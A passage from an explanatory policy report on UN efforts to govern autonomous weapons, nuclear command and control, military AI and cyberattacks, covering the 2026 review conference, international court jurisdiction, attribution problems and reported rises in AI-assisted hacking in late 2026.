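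The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report contains the description and the measures for human control, states that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine, and calls for steps against bias in data and AI models. The ICRC objected that the group had confirmed general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), said the report fell short of the progress states had made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty. Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the elements created no new legal obligations.

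### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what the expert group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the expert group to negotiate a protocol in three sessions during 2027, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The table, based on 日本時事新聞, compares the main proposals with the decision.

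| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

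The bargaining took place behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028 but made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still gave the group a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the verb had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the final document does not identify who objected.

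The conference's adopted final document, published by the UN's disarmament office, confirms the extension to 2028. It instructs the group to produce, by consensus, a text explaining how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can comply. The group must also recommend the text's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group's next session starts on 1 March 2027. The parties endorsed the September elements but could not agree on their own agenda or rules of procedure.

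Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, because the group previously had only to list elements of an instrument and must now write it. But the group still works by consensus, so any party can block a recommendation for a treaty in 2028.

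The General Assembly could start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as the Board envisaged. Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the Convention. The resolution that received 163 votes in October called for negotiations within the Convention, so the vote does not show that most states would join talks outside it. South Africa, for example, wanted a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere.

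### Nuclear launches without human control

The Board said that states should consider a global ban on launches from nuclear weapons platforms that humans do not control. It noted that some states had already made such commitments. The New Agenda has no matching proposal, although Guterres called in June 2024 for all countries to agree that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Such a ban would forbid any system that could fire nuclear missiles without a human decision. The best-known system close to this is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, it still left the last step to officers in a bunker. Nuclear states would probably give up little by accepting the ban, because their leaders already have strong reasons to keep this decision for themselves.

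The ban would not cover AI that warns of an attack or advises on the response. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more. A modern system might combine satellite and radar data, report that an attack was nearly certain and recommend launching within ten minutes. If the president agreed, the launch would comply with the ban because a human had made the decision, but the president, like the officer with the target list, would have had little time to check the recommendation.

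France, the United Kingdom and the United States had gone further in 2022, pledging to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could cover warning and advice, but the pledge does not specify how much a person must check. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement brought in China but covered only the decision itself. Russia joined neither pledge. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, with Russia and the United States voting against. Both pledges are hard to verify, since no state is likely to let rivals inspect the software that runs its nuclear forces.

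### Nuclear disarmament

The Board wanted the Summit of the Future to reaffirm the norm against using nuclear weapons and to include a promise from every nuclear state not to use them first. Independent verification would support the promise, and the Security Council or the General Assembly would commit to act if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons. The Board also called for a date for eliminating all nuclear weapons, with intermediate targets. It suggested 2045, a hundred years after the first nuclear explosions, as a possible date, though one that might seem unrealistic.

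In the New Agenda, Guterres asked nuclear states to commit never to use their nuclear weapons while working towards eliminating them. That is a stronger promise than no first use, which still allows retaliation. He also wanted the states with the largest arsenals to negotiate further reductions, but he did not propose a date for elimination.

A promise not to use nuclear weapons first would reduce an enemy's fear of a surprise attack, and so the pressure to fire early in a crisis. China has made such a promise since 1964. The United States has declined to, partly because its allies rely on the threat of nuclear use to deter a large conventional attack. Such a promise is also hard to verify. Inspectors could check whether a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, but not what its leaders would do in a war.

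The Board also proposed a global commission on military nuclear risks. Its members, scientists and civil society figures nominated by states, would identify the most likely paths to nuclear use and advise nuclear states. It recommended that the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, move from consensus to qualified majority voting so that a few states could no longer block its work. But the Conference would presumably need consensus to change its own rules, and the Board did not explain how to reach it.

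In the Pact, states repeated the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but adopted neither the promise nor the date. In December 2024, the Assembly created a 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Like the Board's commission, the panel relies on independent scientists, but it does not study how a nuclear war might start.

According to the Board's figures, the world's nuclear warheads fell from 63,632 in 1985 to 12,705 in 2022. The treaties behind much of that decline have since lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, which stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Governments are therefore even further from setting a date for eliminating nuclear weapons than they were when the Board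 proposed one.

### Military AI

The Board asked the Summit to agree on a timeline for global rules on the design, development and use of AI, based on common definitions and standards. It suggested that governments, companies and civil society work out the rules in talks under the UN, and that a fund support research on existential risks.

Guterres dealt more directly with AI as a danger to peace. The New Agenda said that developments in AI, including in weapons, were exposing "the insufficiency of existing governance frameworks". He asked states to develop norms for military AI through a multilateral process, and raised the idea of a global body to reduce AI's risks to peace and security while using its benefits for development.

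The General Assembly has since dealt with civilian and military AI separately. In August 2025 it set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. Neither is the security body that Guterres had raised as a possibility. A December 2024 resolution on military AI affirmed that international law applies at every stage, from design to use, and asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views. A follow-up resolution in 2025 arranged informal talks in Geneva for 2026. These talks can cover software that suggests targets or assesses missile warnings, which the autonomous-weapons group largely leaves out, but neither resolution gave states a mandate to negotiate rules for such software.

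## Cyberattacks, digital harms and shared information on risks

In the fourth shift of its report, on digital technology and data, the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism asked states to treat "digital harms" as threats to peace and security and to let international courts act on them. In the fifth shift, it proposed a platform for sharing reliable information about weapons and other security risks. In the New Agenda, Guterres instead asked states to declare essential infrastructure off-limits to malicious cyberactivity and to create an independent mechanism to hold governments to account. By December 2026, states had a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity and a new cybercrime treaty, but they had not created a body to investigate what governments do in cyberspace.

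### What counts as a digital harm

The Board gave examples of digital harms: disinformation campaigns by states, attempts to interfere with another country's digital infrastructure, open-ended internet shutdowns, and hostile online acts by non-state groups. It left defining and measuring digital harms to a proposed Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization, which would include governments, companies and civil society. States would therefore have had to accept digital harms as a security threat before anyone had defined them.

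| Act | Who usually harms whom | Rules that mainly apply |
|---|---|---|
| State disinformation | A government misleads people abroad | Non-intervention, freedom of expression |
| Interference with infrastructure | A government attacks another state's networks | UN Charter and, in war, humanitarian law |
| Long internet shutdown | A government cuts off its own population | Human rights law |
| Attack by a non-state group | Criminals or terrorists harm businesses, services or individuals | National criminal law, cybercrime treaties |

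A single term for all these acts has some practical use because judges need similar technical knowledge to handle any of them. The Board wanted states to train judges for such cases, especially in developing countries. But the acts call for opposite responses from other states, which would help a government whose hospitals had been hacked but put pressure on one that had cut off its own citizens from the internet. The label could also encourage abuse, since a government could call foreign disinformation a security threat and shut down the internet to stop it.

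The Board pointed to lawsuits over internet shutdowns in West Africa. In 2020 the court of the regional bloc ECOWAS ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting internet access during protests in 2017. The judges relied on ordinary human rights law and did not need to find a threat to peace.

Guterres kept the subjects further apart. In the United Nations' New Agenda, he warned that disinformation and hate speech were deadly in volatile societies and criticized social media companies for putting profit above user safety. But he set out his thinking on disinformation in a separate policy brief, and his cyber recommendations concentrate on infrastructure and state conduct. States also dealt with internet shutdowns outside security policy. They committed to refrain from such shutdowns in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future.

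### Whom the two courts can judge

The Board asked states to consider expanding the mandates of the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court so that the courts could respond to digital threats to peace. It did not say which powers either court lacked.

The International Court of Justice can already hear disputes between states over cyberattacks, because its Statute covers any question of international law. But both states must consent, whether by special agreement, through a treaty clause or by a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. Among the Security Council's permanent members, only the United Kingdom has such a declaration in force. To make jurisdiction compulsory, states would have to amend the Statute, which follows the same procedure as amending the UN Charter, so any permanent member could block it. The General Assembly could more easily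 ask the court for an advisory opinion on how the law applies to cyberattacks. This would not require any state's consent, but the opinion would not be binding.

The International Criminal Court tries individuals, not governments, for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) points out that the court also cannot try a company or an AI system, though it can try the people who use one. It normally has jurisdiction only if the crime took place at least partly in a member state or the accused is a national of one, but the Security Council can also refer a situation to it. China, India, Russia and the United States are not members of the court.

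The territorial rule can apply to cyberattacks that cross borders. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) gives the example of someone in one country who disables a hospital's computers in another, killing patients. The prosecutor's office considers this crime to take place in both countries, as it would if the attacker had fired a missile across the border. The office does not expect to claim jurisdiction merely because malicious code passed through a member state's cables or servers.

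Wilmshurst and her co-authors conclude that the International Criminal Court's four main crimes need no new law to cover acts committed by computer, so the Board's wider mandate is unnecessary for the gravest attacks. To cover the other acts on the Board's list, the court's members would have to amend the Rome Statute, its founding treaty, by a two-thirds majority, and a new crime would bind only the members that accepted it. Disinformation would need the biggest change. The court can try someone for inciting genocide on social media, but a campaign to discredit a foreign election is not a crime under its Statute.

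### A state-backed attack on a power grid

If hackers working for one government shut down another country's electricity, patients could die when hospitals lost power. The injured state could sue at the International Court of Justice if both governments had accepted its jurisdiction. If the hackers were not officials, the injured state would have to prove that the other government had directed or controlled the operation. The court could order that government to stop and pay compensation. The injured state could ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but a permanent member could veto that.

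The International Criminal Court would look for the people who gave the orders or carried them out, and its powers would depend on whether the countries were at war. Many war crimes require an "attack", which humanitarian law defines as an act of violence. Some governments and scholars limit this to operations that cause physical damage. The ICRC also counts foreseeable indirect harm, such as the death of intensive-care patients after a cyberattack on the grid. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor took a similar view in its draft, but did not decide whether the term covers an operation that stops computers from working without risking death, injury or damage. A two-hour blackout that only inconvenienced people might therefore not be a war crime.

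If the grid also supplies an army base, it could be a lawful target. Prosecutors might then have to show that the attackers knew the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

A war crime requires an armed conflict. The draft policy says that hacking a power grid can amount to murder as a crime against humanity if the hacker means to kill or knows that deaths will follow in the ordinary course of events. The killing must also be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so a single blackout in peacetime would probably fall outside the court's jurisdiction, even if it killed people.

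The International Criminal Court prosecutor's office issued its final policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. The American Society of International Law described it as the first major policy by an international prosecuting authority on how new technologies affect its work. The office promised to treat cyber-enabled crimes "on an equal basis with other types of criminality" and to pursue those who facilitate them as well as those who commit them, according to GMA Integrated News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*. As CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* explains, the policy creates no new crimes and does not widen the court's jurisdiction, so it is not the expansion the Board wanted.

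CADE knew of no public case at the court that focused on cyber-enabled crimes. Wilmshurst and colleagues cite a Reuters report from June 2024 that the prosecutor's office was investigating cyberattacks in Ukraine as possible war crimes. National courts have gone a little further with simpler cases. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have convicted or tried fighters from Iraq and Syria who posed with mutilated bodies in photos or videos, some of which circulated on social media. According to Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes*, using deepfakes to tamper with evidence may also be easier to prosecute than a sophisticated attack on infrastructure.

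### Attribution and outside judgment

Guterres wanted infrastructure "essential for public services and to the functioning of society" to be off-limits to both states and non-state groups. Part of this was already covered by the eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace that the General Assembly endorsed in 2015. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that violate international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure. A declaration would extend the rule to criminals and terrorists, though they would presumably not comply.

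Guterres's accountability mechanism was the more ambitious proposal. It would deal with states' malicious use of cyberspace, improve compliance with the agreed norms and reduce the incentives to break them. He did not say who would run the investigations or what would happen to a state found responsible.

Such a mechanism would first have to establish who carried out an attack, a problem known as attribution. Investigators must trace the computers and code, identify the people who used them, and determine whether those people worked for a government. Attackers can route an operation through hijacked machines in other countries or imitate another group's methods. Before the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, hackers built malware that resembled the work of a North Korean group. US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over it in October 2020. The same indictment covered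 an attack that had cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine almost five years earlier, in December 2015.

Governments also keep much of the evidence secret to protect their intelligence sources. The United Kingdom and the United States say that the law does not require them to publish the evidence when they accuse another state. An independent body would need its own investigators, information from security companies, or governments willing to share intelligence with people they do not control.

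Chemical weapons control offers a precedent. In June 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let its staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. But that organization already had a treaty, inspectors and laboratories that could test samples, and a cyber mechanism would start with none of these.

Russia has long argued that voluntary norms are too weak and that states should negotiate a binding treaty on information security. Many Western governments think existing law is sufficient and fear that such a treaty would help governments control what their citizens read. Russia and China also reject accusations of hacking as unproven. An impartial investigation might address that complaint, but they would have to accept any findings against them. The United States regards attribution as a decision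 for each state, so it also has a reason to reject an outside body's judgment. In August 2023 a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warned that states wary of binding instruments might not accept the New Agenda's recommendations.

### The Multi-Stakeholder Security Transparency Platform

The Board also thought that governments were losing trust in one another partly because they lacked shared information. It proposed a Multi-Stakeholder Security Transparency Platform to link existing arms control bodies and registers with scientists and security experts. The platform would track arms flows and technological risks, counter disinformation and suggest confidence-building measures, and it could also work with regional bodies. The Board wanted it to be a "connective node" for existing work rather than a standalone initiative.

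Two UN registers would be obvious sources. The UN Register of Conventional Arms collects reports on transfers of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons, and the other collects reports on states' military spending. The Board cited both as examples of transparency mechanisms that states were using less.

The case for the platform starts from the risk that a government seeing its neighbour buy missiles will assume the worst and buy more of its own, even if the neighbour only wants to defend itself. Reliable figures can correct an exaggerated fear. Better information does not always produce trust, because it can also confirm that a fear is justified, but it may still give other states more time to react.

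The Board compared its proposal with the way scientists assess climate change. Climate scientists can measure temperatures without a government's cooperation, but governments keep much of the important information about their armies secret. Reporting to the arms register peaked around 2000 at more than 120 states, and by the early 2020s the number had fallen to about half that or less. A platform built on those reports would have the same gaps. States that stopped reporting because they distrust their rivals or do not want to reveal weaknesses would have little new reason to resume. Independent experts could fill some gaps with satellite images, trade records and published budgets, but a government might dismiss their findings as hostile.

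Cyberweapons are even harder to count because, unlike tanks, they can lose their usefulness once a state declares them. A state that discloses a secret software flaw gives its opponents the chance to repair it. The platform could more realistically report on attacks that have already happened.

The New Agenda contains no such platform, and states did not create one in the Pact. They took a smaller step towards the same aim in May 2024, when the UN opened a directory of national contacts whom governments can call during a serious cyber incident. More than a hundred states joined. The directory helps officials reach each other quickly but does not assess risks or check what governments report.

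### Cyber rules and attacks in late 2026

A UN working group open to all states discussed cybersecurity for four years and agreed in July 2025 on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. It has annual plenary meetings, a review conference every five years and two thematic groups, one of which concentrates on helping countries build their defences. The Global Mechanism decides by consensus and cannot investigate a state or rule that it has broken a norm, so it falls well short of the accountability mechanism Guterres wanted. It also remains a place for discussion, although the Board had specifically asked states to go beyond "deliberative forums" such as the working group.

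The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. It requires members to outlaw acts such as hacking and online fraud and to help one another collect electronic evidence. This could strengthen courts and police against non-state attackers, as the Board and Guterres both wanted, but the convention provides no way to judge governments for their own attacks. It needs forty ratifications to take effect and was not yet in force when Just Security discussed it in early 2026. Human rights groups object that its rules on sharing evidence cover any serious crime, which a repressive government could define to include dissent.

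National agencies reported a surge in attacks that autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first sixteen days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to have involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

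These attacks fit the Board's description of digital harms, and their targets include the kind Guterres wanted to protect. The British agency found nothing new in the methods, but AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. For a hospital with outdated software, technical help of the kind the Global Mechanism is supposed to encourage would probably be more useful in the short term than a court or an accountability mechanism. Those would matter more if a government was behind the attack and investigators could prove it.
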